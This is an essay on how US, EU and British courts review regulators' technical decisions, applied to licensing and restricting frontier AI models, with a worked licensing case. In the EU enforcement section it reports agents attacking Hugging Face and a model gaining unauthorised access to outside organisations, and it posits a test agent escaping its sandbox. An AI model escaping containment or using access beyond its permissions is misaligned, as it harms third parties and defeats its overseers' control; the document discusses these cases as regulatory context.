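Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, questioned the assumption behind most writing on administrative law that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. They compared appeals court decisions from the mid-1960s, mid-1970s and mid-1980s, and followed up cases that courts had sent back to agencies. Challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of these remanded cases, so a remand often made a practical difference, but in most cases the agency's position survived without a major change. The newest of these decisions are now about 40 years old, and those from the 1960s and 1970s predate both *State Farm* and *Chevron*.

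Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found much weaker effects. She examined all 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollution under one part of the Clean Air Act. Fewer than 8% led to a court judgment. Environmental groups did well when they sued, but winning often changed little. Of five rules the courts sent back to the EPA, it had fixed only one by the time of her study, and that took ten years. Where a court had cancelled a standard and the EPA hadn't replaced it, no federal limit applied, so winning may have left the air dirtier.

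Her sample of litigated rules is tiny and comes from one agency. William Jordan's conclusion in 2000 was more optimistic. He studied rules that the D.C. Circuit had remanded between 1985 and 1995 and found that the remands had not significantly hindered agencies in achieving their goals.

Glicksman and Hammond suggest reconciling the two by supposing that an agency moves quickly after a remand if the work suits its own policy and the President's, and slowly if it doesn't. In *Michigan*, the EPA wanted its rule back before President Obama left office. In another case, the EPA took 15 years to reissue rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back without cancelling them or setting a deadline. Their hypothesis rests on a few case studies, but it gives a challenger good reason to ask the court for a timetable. Without one, an AI regulator that disliked a ruling could leave a defective licence in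 force beyond the model's useful life.

### Whether the judge or the doctrine matters

Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, used appeals court votes up to 2006 to test whether hard-look review is neutral. They found a partisan pattern in individual judges' votes, which was stronger when all three judges on a panel had been appointed by presidents of the same party. They concluded that politics doesn't dominate judges' votes, but that their findings raise "grave doubts" about hard-look review as a neutral safeguard. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, reported the same partisan pattern in disputes over what statutes mean.

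An AI regulator should probably expect some political division among judges, although nobody knows which judges would take which side. Strict AI rules don't clearly belong to either party, whereas the judges in these studies were reviewing pollution and labour decisions whose political direction was easy to code. The arbitrariness test has changed less since 2006 than the rules on statutory interpretation, so the evidence on arbitrariness review is less dated.

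*Chevron* may have restrained judges' politics on questions of law. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018) found in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* that partisan differences shrank but didn't vanish when appeals courts applied *Chevron*. An earlier article by two of them, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), covered 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 71% of the time, and their success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the court applied *Chevron* than when it didn't. That gap may not all be due to *Chevron*, because judges who already agreed with an agency may have been readier to apply it.

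Stiglitz (2026, *Deference Realities*) tried to avoid that problem by comparing whole periods instead of individual cases. He used language models, trained on examples labelled by legal experts, to classify about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875. He then compared agencies' success before and after courts adopted more deferential doctrines, in the late 1930s and again in 1984, and found no consistent link between deference and success. He argues that judges don't have time to re-examine most cases closely, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the doctrine. He also argues that they can usually find a way around the doctrine in the few cases they care strongly about.

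Stiglitz acknowledges that his result doesn't prove deference is irrelevant. Agencies may try bolder readings of statutes when they expect deference, which would keep their success rate level even though the doctrine had changed their behaviour. A survey of 128 federal officials who draft rules supports that possibility. According to Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?*, these officials often thought about *Chevron* when interpreting statutes. Stiglitz's main comparisons also end before *Loper Bright*, and Craig's early count of decisions citing that ruling is too selective to show the ruling's effect. For now, a regulator can't tell whether the end of *Chevron* will make it lose many more cases.

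### Defensive regulators and better analysis

Critics of strict review worry most about decisions that never reach a court. In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that hard-look review makes agencies reluctant to start new rules, try flexible methods or revisit old standards, a problem known as ossification. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described how the federal car safety agency, after losing in court, turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars. Recalls were easier to defend, but they dealt with faults in existing models and did little to make future ones safer.

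Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the broader claim in 2010, using records of thousands of federal rules from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies still issued many rules and finished them fairly quickly. Procedural constraints, such as White House review, were sometimes associated with faster completion, though the association weakened as a proposal aged. This is good evidence that rulemaking was not generally paralyzed, but weaker evidence about the effect of judicial review, because courts could review almost all of these rules and the study had no comparable group that was exempt. Routine rules also greatly outnumbered contentious ones, and the records couldn't include rules that officials were too nervous to propose.

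Defenders reply that the prospect of review improves an agency's work. William Pedersen, an EPA lawyer, wrote in 1975 that detailed scrutiny by judges strengthened the agency staff who cared about sound data and methods. Mark Seidenfeld made a similar case in 2002, drawing on psychological research that people tend to reason more carefully when they expect to justify their method to someone whose opinion they can't predict. Neither showed that the resulting decisions were better for the public. Moffa's finding that longer explanations don't survive review more often suggests that some of the additional work is padding.

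Both effects seem likely for an AI regulator, but in different parts of its work. It would make only a few high-stakes licensing decisions a year, so answering every serious objection would add little work and could bring considerable benefit. Testing standards are more vulnerable to ossification because they need frequent revision, and each revision gives someone another chance to sue.

Developers would exert more of this pressure than safety groups. Wagner counted an average of 85 informal contacts for each air pollution rule before the EPA proposed it, mostly with industry, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. About 85% of the EPA's changes to its proposals weakened them. Wagner suspects that the threat of litigation gives companies more leverage, although she can't separate this from their other advantages with her data. The imbalance could be greater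 in AI, because a developer that was refused a licence would almost always have standing to sue, while a safety group often wouldn't. A regulator that mainly wanted to avoid being sued would then have a reason to grant doubtful licences.

The regulator might also avoid formal decisions, much as the car safety agency avoided setting standards. If officials can get a developer to delay a release by asking privately, they don't need to publish a threshold or defend it in court. Stricter review of formal decisions could encourage officials to rely on private requests, which courts have the least power to examine.

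## How European Union and British courts review technical regulators

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a statute that lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market. No court appears to have ruled on that power yet, but EU judges have reviewed decisions about antibiotics, pesticides and mergers for decades and would probably treat a decision about AI similarly. Britain appears to have no comparable statute, so Parliament would have to create a regulator before British courts could review its decisions.

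### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these companies to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, because an EU regulator can tell a company that its safeguards are too weak even if it followed its own framework perfectly.

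These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

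| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or have independent experts test it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
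| Interim measures (July 2026 regulation) | Keep a model off the market | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company was at least negligent and had a chance to answer the preliminary findings |

A developer could dispute the meaning of Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The article lets the European Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can request better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The next clause, on restricting or recalling a model, doesn't require an evaluation. A developer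 would say the Commission can't avoid the evaluation by choosing the harsher measure. The Commission's reading, that it can restrict or recall a model without an evaluation, fits the words better, but the developer's makes more sense of the article as a whole.

The legal basis for interim measures is weaker. The Commission gave itself the power to impose them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules. The Act had authorised it to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and neither phrase obviously covers an order to keep a model off the market. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found that the Commission had an implied power to issue interim orders in competition cases because a final decision might come too late.

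### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman warned developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

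The first dispute is likely to concern models that escaped during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information, and had apparently not fined a company or restricted a model.

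If the Commission does open proceedings, a court may have to decide whether the Act applied to these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The two provisions could be reconciled by reading the Act to cover risks from developing a model that the company later sells, but not a purely experimental model. On that reading, whether the Act applied would depend largely on which models escaped. EU judges would decide this legal question themselves, as American judges do after *Loper Bright*.

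### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and justify that decision. More than two dozen companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

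The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a company may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but following the Code does not, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies.

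Signing the Code still has legal value. The AI Office and a board of national representatives assessed it as adequate in August 2025, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. EU courts also hold the Commission to its own published guidelines unless it gives good reasons to depart from them. A signatory could argue that the same principle applies to a code the Commission has endorsed. That argument would be strongest for a specific instruction in the Code and weak for a general promise to keep risk acceptable. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act, though the AI Act doesn't explain how that would change the code's legal effect.

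### Getting into the EU courts

*Recital 169* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the EU courts can review every Commission decision under the Act. The procedure comes from Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company normally has two months to sue in the General Court, and can appeal to the Court of Justice only on points of law. The grounds for review are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or other EU law, and misuse of powers.

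An act must have binding legal effects to be reviewable. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but a company that ignores the request risks a fine, so a court would probably treat a request to restrict a model as reviewable. Preliminary findings usually aren't reviewable, since the company can contest them when it challenges the final decision.

The company that receives a decision automatically has standing. Other people usually have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice rejected a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could import clementines, so nothing set his business apart. In 2021 it applied the same test to families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who wanted stronger EU climate targets, and held that they were not individually concerned even though climate change affected each family differently.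 An AI safety group would face the same problem, even with excellent evidence that a model was dangerous. Companies that build products on a developer's model may do better, because the Act lets them complain to the AI Office and the July regulation gives them a hearing before the Office closes a case they started.

### Manifest error and careful examination

When a decision involves complex technical judgement, EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment". The challenger has to produce enough evidence to make the decision-maker's view of the facts implausible. Showing that another view was equally reasonable isn't enough. The courts balance this deferential standard with strict duties on how the decision-maker reaches its view.

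Those duties come mainly from *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts and decided that a European equivalent existed. The Court of Justice held that an institution with wide technical discretion must examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of the case, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission had breached all three duties. Its experts lacked the necessary knowledge of the university's fields, the university had no chance to explain what it needed the microscope for, and the decision gave barely any reasons.

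The AI Office could easily make the first of these mistakes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. American judges rarely ask who advised an agency, but a developer in the EU could object that none of the office's experts had ever evaluated an autonomous agent. The Commission can answer this by appointing outside evaluators or consulting its scientific panel of 60 experts.

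### Precaution: *Pfizer*

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on regulating before the science is settled. Farmers added small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer made, to animal feed to promote growth. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and to related medicines that hospitals needed, and then spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. Despite this advice, the Council, where national governments legislate, banned it across the EU in December 1998.

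The court that is now the General Court upheld the ban. It held that public authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. They can then make the political choice of how much risk is acceptable, but they can't insist on no risk at all.

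The Council was also free to reject its committee's conclusion, because elected governments, not scientific advisers, are responsible for public health. But its reasons had to be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the advice. The Council met that standard by drawing on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports by other expert bodies.

For a frontier model, a scenario in which an AI system might someday seize a power grid would probably be too hypothetical. Tests in which the model completed several steps of such an attack could be enough, even if it never finished the attack. This standard resembles the one in *Ethyl*, the American case on leaded gasoline, but *Pfizer* puts more emphasis on the quality of the scientific assessment and specifies more precisely what officials must do when they overrule their advisers.

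EU officials must consider the costs of a restriction even when they impose it as a precaution. On the same day in May 2018, the General Court upheld EU restrictions on three pesticides that endangered bees but cancelled most of those on a fourth, fipronil. The Commission had never assessed the costs of restricting fipronil or the consequences of doing nothing, although its own guidelines on precaution called for that assessment. The Commission was required to do the assessment, though it could have been brief.

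### Predictions: *Tetra Laval*

The EU courts checked a prediction more closely in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval owned Tetra Pak, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and wanted to buy Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger in 2001 because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its power over carton customers to push them towards Sidel's machines, and so come to dominate the market for those machines too.

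The lower court annulled the Commission's decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must check whether its evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it is complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Predictions need particular care because several chains of cause and effect are possible. The Commission's forecast depended on fast growth in the use of plastic bottles for products such as milk, and the evidence didn't adequately support that growth. The Commission had also refused to consider Tetra's promises about how it would behave after the merger.

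An AI regulator might predict a similar chain of events, in which criminals get around a safeguard, they use the model to write malware, and the malware causes more damage than existing tools do. A court following *Tetra Laval* would ask for evidence of each step. If the developer had offered to monitor users and suspend suspicious accounts, the court would expect the regulator to consider whether these measures would prevent any of those steps.

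*Pfizer* and *Tetra Laval* seem to require different amounts of proof. In merger cases like *Tetra Laval*, the Commission must show that harm to competition is more likely than not, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023. Under the precautionary principle, which the court applied in *Pfizer*, officials can act on a serious risk even when the harm is much less likely. The AI Act's phrase "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" is closer to the *Pfizer* standard, so the Commission probably wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. *Tetra Laval* would still govern how judges checked the evidence for the risk.

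Judges can apply that check to laboratory science as well as economics. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of some powdered titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. The expert committee had relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the powder. The committee used the density of single particles to decide whether the dose had simply overloaded the rats' lungs, although the particles clump together and then take up more space. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. Leventhal criticised the EPA's deterioration factors in *International Harvester* on very similar grounds, so review for "manifest error" can be more searching than the name suggests.

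Developers may find the courts too slow, however. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while it considered the case, and the court refused. The court's final ruling came almost four years after the ban. Tetra got a first ruling within a year because the court used a fast-track procedure, but even a case that short would outlast several model releases.

### Fines

The courts have much more freedom over fines. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, including the power to "cancel, reduce or increase" a fine, so judges can replace the Commission's view of the right amount with their own. A company that appeals therefore takes a small risk of a larger fine. In 2007 the court slightly raised one imposed on the chemical company BASF.

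Unlimited jurisdiction covers only the fine. If the Commission found that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, the court would still review that finding for errors of law, fact and assessment. A judge could therefore fully recalculate a €20 million fine but would defer to the Commission on an order to withdraw the developer's model, even though withdrawal might cost the developer far more.

### British law and scientific judgement

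In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving cars, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions about people, and the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies. As of December 2026, Britain appears to have no general AI statute and no power to license frontier models or recall unsafe ones. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and its findings don't bind them.

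If Parliament created a regulator, a developer could challenge its decisions by judicial review, usually within three months. British judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and they enforce fair procedure. They are more restrained in reviewing the substance of a decision. Under the *Wednesbury* test (1948), a decision is irrational if it is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it.

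Modern British courts also ask whether the reasoning behind a decision contains a serious flaw. In 2018 the High Court quashed a cut to criminal defence lawyers' fees because the government had relied on a statistical analysis with serious errors. This review resembles *State Farm*, though a British court is less likely to fault a regulator for failing to discuss an alternative. The common law also imposes no general duty to give reasons.

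*Mott v Environment Agency* (2016) shows how restrained the courts are when they review scientific judgments. Nigel Mott caught salmon in the Severn estuary with rows of conical baskets. The agency limited his catch to 30 fish in 2012, and to fewer in each of the next two years, to protect the River Wye's salmon. It relied on a genetic study to estimate how many of the salmon in the estuary came from the Wye. The trial judge thought the study couldn't support the agency's conclusions and ruled the limits irrational.

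The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that judges should be very slow to find that an expert body has reached a perverse scientific conclusion, particularly when Parliament gave that body the task and the decision involves prediction. The agency's method was open to criticism, but scientists often have to work with imperfect data. O'Connor's opinion in *Baltimore Gas* takes a similar position.

Mott won on a different ground. The limits cut the value of his fishing right by at least 95%, and the agency had paid him nothing. The Court of Appeal and, in 2018, the Supreme Court held that this put an excessive burden on him and breached his right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. Companies also have this right, so a developer could argue that an order was disproportionate to the danger without having to prove that the regulator's science was irrational. But Mott had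 done nothing wrong and bore almost the whole cost of protecting the fish. A court would have less sympathy for a developer whose own product had created the risk.

British courts can also be strict when the government singles out one company on security grounds. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of fears about nuclear weapons. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have warned the bank first, and that it had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks posed too. That reasoning would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

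### One restriction order in three legal systems

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its sealed environment in 6 of a regulator's 200 test runs. The developer repairs the flaw and submits 200 new runs with no escapes. The regulator's scientific panel advises that the repair is probably adequate. The regulator gives the developer five working days to comment, then orders it to supply the agent only to vetted customers. It rejects the panel's advice in two sentences, doesn't mention the new runs and never considers the burden on other customers. Assume that the British and American regulators have clear statutory power to make such an order, and that the statutes contain no further rules on how to make it.

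| Weakness in the order | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the new runs | Fails the duty of careful examination | Probably unlawful if the regulator ignored them | Probably arbitrary |
| Two-sentence rejection of the panel's advice | Fails under *Pfizer* | Might survive if the reason was rational | Uncertain |
| No assessment of costs | Probably fails | Probably survives, apart from a property rights claim | Depends on the statute |
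| Five working days to comment | Too short unless the case was urgent | Depends on what was fair | Probably enough if the developer knew the evidence |

The developer would probably win in all three systems because the new runs bear directly on whether the agent is still dangerous. British courts let a regulator decide which factors to consider if the statute doesn't specify them, but they don't let it ignore something so obviously relevant.

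The results would differ if the regulator had read the new runs and still disagreed with its panel. It would have a good argument, because zero escapes in 200 runs is statistically compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 1.5%, and customers might run the agent millions of times. A British court would probably accept that argument even if the regulator had put it briefly. An American court would want to see it in the decision or the administrative record, but wouldn't require the regulator to match the panel's level of scientific detail. The EU court would require that level of detail, and would probably also annul the order for the missing cost assessment.

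The EU developer could rely on a more specific rule about timing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that AI companies also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. That regulation normally gives a business at least ten working days to respond before authorities restrict its product. A developer given only five days would have to show that it could have defended itself better with more time, but not that the Commission would have decided differently.

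Under a 1981 statute that Parliament amended in 2015, a British court must normally refuse a remedy, even for a proven error, if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without that error. A regulator that could show it would have restricted the agent anyway might therefore keep its order in force. The EU court would usually annul the order, although it can keep an annulled act in force for a time. A US court could also leave the restriction in place by remanding without vacatur.

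## A worked case: one set of test results, two opposite licensing decisions

Suppose Congress forbids developers to release a frontier model without a licence, which a new regulator may grant if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the model won't materially help people make biological weapons. The statute, the regulator and the test results are fictional. Senators have been negotiating a real bill that would let the government block certain models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the senators had not published any text.

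The fictional statute lets the regulator attach conditions to a licence and define "materially" by rule. The regulator must publish its evidence, take written comments for 30 days and explain its decision. After notice and comment, it has adopted a rule that access to a model must not raise novices' success at a harmless laboratory task by more than 15 percentage points. The rule sets no standard for how sure the regulator must be that a model is within this limit.

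### The trial

The regulator recruits 60 people with little laboratory experience and splits them at random into two groups of 30. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Six people succeed without the model and ten with it.

Difference = 10/30 − 6/30 = 33.3% − 20.0% = 13.3 points

Standard error = √(0.200 × 0.800/30 + 0.333 × 0.667/30) ≈ 0.113, or 11.3 points

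95% interval ≈ 13.3 ± (1.96 × 11.3) = 13.3 ± 22.1, or about −9 to +35 points

The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary from one such trial to the next. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains, if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The best estimate here is just under the limit, but the results are consistent with both no effect and an effect more than twice the limit.

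A larger trial would narrow the interval. If both groups succeeded 20% of the time, the number of people per group needed for a margin of 15 points either side would be:

n = 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 × (1.96/0.15)² ≈ 55

Even that wouldn't reliably clear a harmless model. With 55 people per group, the whole interval falls below the limit only if the measured difference is zero or less, and chance alone would put that difference above zero about half the time. The table assumes that the model has no effect and that both groups succeed 20% of the time.

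| People per group | Margin either side | Chance that the whole interval is below 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points | About 31% |
| 55 | 15 points | About 50% |
| 100 | 11 points | About 76% |
| 185 | 8 points | About 95% |

Real trials have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, they called the trial underpowered.

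The choice of task can matter as much as the number of people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems solved at a computer. A regulator that used such problems as its proxy might see a danger that a laboratory task would not reveal. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to show that a harmless proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. They also measure help as a ratio. A limit in percentage points could allow a model that raised success from 5% to 19%, nearly a fourfold increase, but block one that raised it from 50% to 66%.

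The regulator's file contains two more documents. An outside team spent two weeks attacking the model's safeguards and found two ways past them, both of which the developer has closed. The developer has also offered to release the model only to vetted laboratories at first, although its system for checking customers' identities won't be ready until March.

### Four possible decisions

A hurried regulator could decide either way in a sentence. It could grant the licence because "no significant effect was found", or refuse it because "the risk is unacceptable". It could also write a fuller decision. A reasoned grant might read:

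> The trial alone does not show that this model is under the limit. The best estimate is a rise of 13 points, and the true figure could be zero or more than 30. We still find reasonable assurance for a release from the developer's own servers. The volunteers used the model without its safeguards. Experts attacked those safeguards for two weeks and found two ways past them, which the developer has closed. The developer will watch for others and can withdraw the model within an hour. This licence lasts six months and does not cover publishing the weights. The developer must complete a trial with 185 people per group before we renew it, but today's finding does not depend on that trial.

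A reasoned refusal might read:

> The best estimate, 13 points, is under the limit, but the limit applies to the model's real effect, and this trial is too small to show whether that effect is zero or more than 30 points. We give the safeguards little weight because experts got past them twice in two weeks and criminals will have longer. We rejected a release to vetted laboratories because the developer cannot yet check who its customers are. A mistaken refusal would cost the developer months of sales, whereas a mistaken licence could help someone kill thousands of people. We will reconsider when the developer has completed a trial with 185 people per group, or when its identity checks work.

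A safety group sues over the grant, and the developer sues over the refusal. The group may struggle to establish standing, but suppose the court hears its case.

### Authority: what "reasonable assurance" means

Congress expressly created the licence, so the major questions doctrine gives the developer little help. Congress also let the regulator define "materially", so a court would probably accept the 15-point limit. The harder question is what "reasonable assurance" means, which the judge decides under *Loper Bright*. Each challenger would offer a reading that decides the case in its favour. The safety group would argue that reasonable assurance requires the whole 95% interval to be below the limit, while the developer would argue that an estimate below the limit is enough.

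Nuclear law also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance". When the owner of the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey applied to renew its licence, local groups worried about corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor argued that the phrase required 95% confidence that the steel was thick enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied in *In the Matter of AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009) that the phrase doesn't stand for 95% or any other confidence level. It requires sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations, which the applicant must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The Third Circuit upheld the renewal in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011).

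A court would probably read the AI statute similarly and leave the regulator some room to decide how certain it must be. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the nuclear phrase came from the commission's own regulations, and the Third Circuit deferred to the commission's reading of them more readily than *Kisor* would now allow. The Third Circuit also stressed that Congress had given the commission unusually broad discretion.

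If the judge instead fixed the meaning at "more likely than not", the trial alone would barely help the developer. Someone who thought every size of effect equally likely beforehand would, after seeing the results, put the chance that the true rise is below 15 points at about 56%. The evidence about safeguards would then decide the case. If the judge adopted either challenger's stricter reading, the judge would overturn one of the two reasoned decisions, however well the regulator had written it.

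In its one-sentence refusal, the regulator called the risk "unacceptable". Congress set a different test, so the court can't tell whether the regulator applied that test or its own.

### Procedure: the same steps for all four

In each version, the regulator published the trial results, the safeguards report and the developer's offer, then took comments for 30 days. The statute doesn't require a public hearing or a second trial, so under *Vermont Yankee* neither challenger can win by arguing that the regulator should have held one.

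The result could change if the safeguards report arrived after the comment period closed and the regulator relied on it anyway. Either challenger could argue that the regulator broke its duty to publish its evidence. Under *Shinseki*, the challenger would normally have to show that the error mattered. To do so, the safety group might produce an expert who had found a third way past the safeguards. The developer might show that both known attacks needed a skilled programmer, which would make them less useful to a novice.

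### Why the one-sentence decisions could fall

"No significant effect was found" is accurate, because the interval includes zero. But a trial this small would often miss a dangerous effect. If the model raised success from 20% to 35%, exactly the limit, the trial would find a significant effect only about one time in four. It would miss a rise twice as large more than a quarter of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers with a non-significant result should test whether the effect lies within bounds they set in advance, rather than report "no significant difference".

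A court has rejected similar reasoning about an insecticide. The EPA found the evidence on how sulfoxaflor, which is very toxic to honey bees, affected young bees and the long-term health of colonies inconclusive, and asked the manufacturer, Dow, for more studies. In 2013 it gave the product full approval without them. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. U.S.E.P.A* (2015), the EPA and Dow argued that inconclusive studies proved the product did no unreasonable harm. The court answered that "neither logic nor precedent can sustain this position." The court applied the substantial-evidence test, which one of the judges described as less deferential than arbitrary-and-capricious review, but a regulator that treated inconclusive evidence as proof of safety would probably fail either test.

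The regulator's lawyers might tell the judge that the safeguards make the model safe anyway. *Chenery* bars that argument if the regulator didn't rely on it when making the decision. A lenient judge might still uphold a short decision if a staff memo from the time made the reasoning clear, so the safety group couldn't be certain of winning.

The developer has an even simpler case against the one-sentence refusal, "the risk is unacceptable". The regulator set a limit of 15 points, measured 13 and refused the licence without mentioning either number. The sulfoxaflor ruling also supports the developer here, although in that case the agency had been too lenient. A few measurements had exceeded the EPA's own threshold for further testing, and the EPA asked the court to treat the results as close enough. The Ninth Circuit held the EPA to that threshold, even though the EPA now considered it too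 cautious. The regulator also ignored the developer's offer to start with vetted laboratories, much as the car safety agency ignored airbags in *State Farm*.

### Why both reasoned decisions could stand

The same evidence can support opposite findings. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966), when it reversed an appeals court that had thrown out the commission's award against a shipping line because substantial evidence supported the contrary conclusion. A judge may therefore have to uphold the grant or refusal of the AI licence even if they would have decided the other way. But a single regulator couldn't issue both decisions on this file without explaining why it had changed its mind.

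The safety group's best argument against the reasoned grant is that nobody orders a second trial if the first gave reasonable assurance. Objectors at Oyster Creek made a similar argument, because the commission had told its staff to ensure that a further structural analysis of the steel shell was adequate. But the commission had also written that the existing safety finding "stands on its own", and the Third Circuit accepted that. The last sentence of the reasoned grant likewise says that its finding does not depend on the second trial. That statement would be worthless if the rest of the decision relied on the second trial, so the evidence about safeguards and the limits on release have to be enough for now.

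The outside team's two successes could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that two weeks was too short to find other weaknesses. A court would probably leave that judgement to the regulator under *Baltimore Gas*, because the decision discloses the uncertainty and explains why the regulator acted despite it.

The developer would again rely on its estimate of 13 points to challenge the reasoned refusal. The regulator would answer that the rule concerns what a model does, which may differ from an estimate based on 60 people. That is a natural reading of the rule, but the regulator should have published it before the developer applied. If the regulator had already licensed another model on an equally small trial with a similar result, *Fox* would require it to admit the change and explain it. The developer could also cite *International Harvester*, which requires an agency to defend its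 method even when the applicant bears the burden of proof. The regulator defends its method by stating the margin of error and saying which mistake it fears more.

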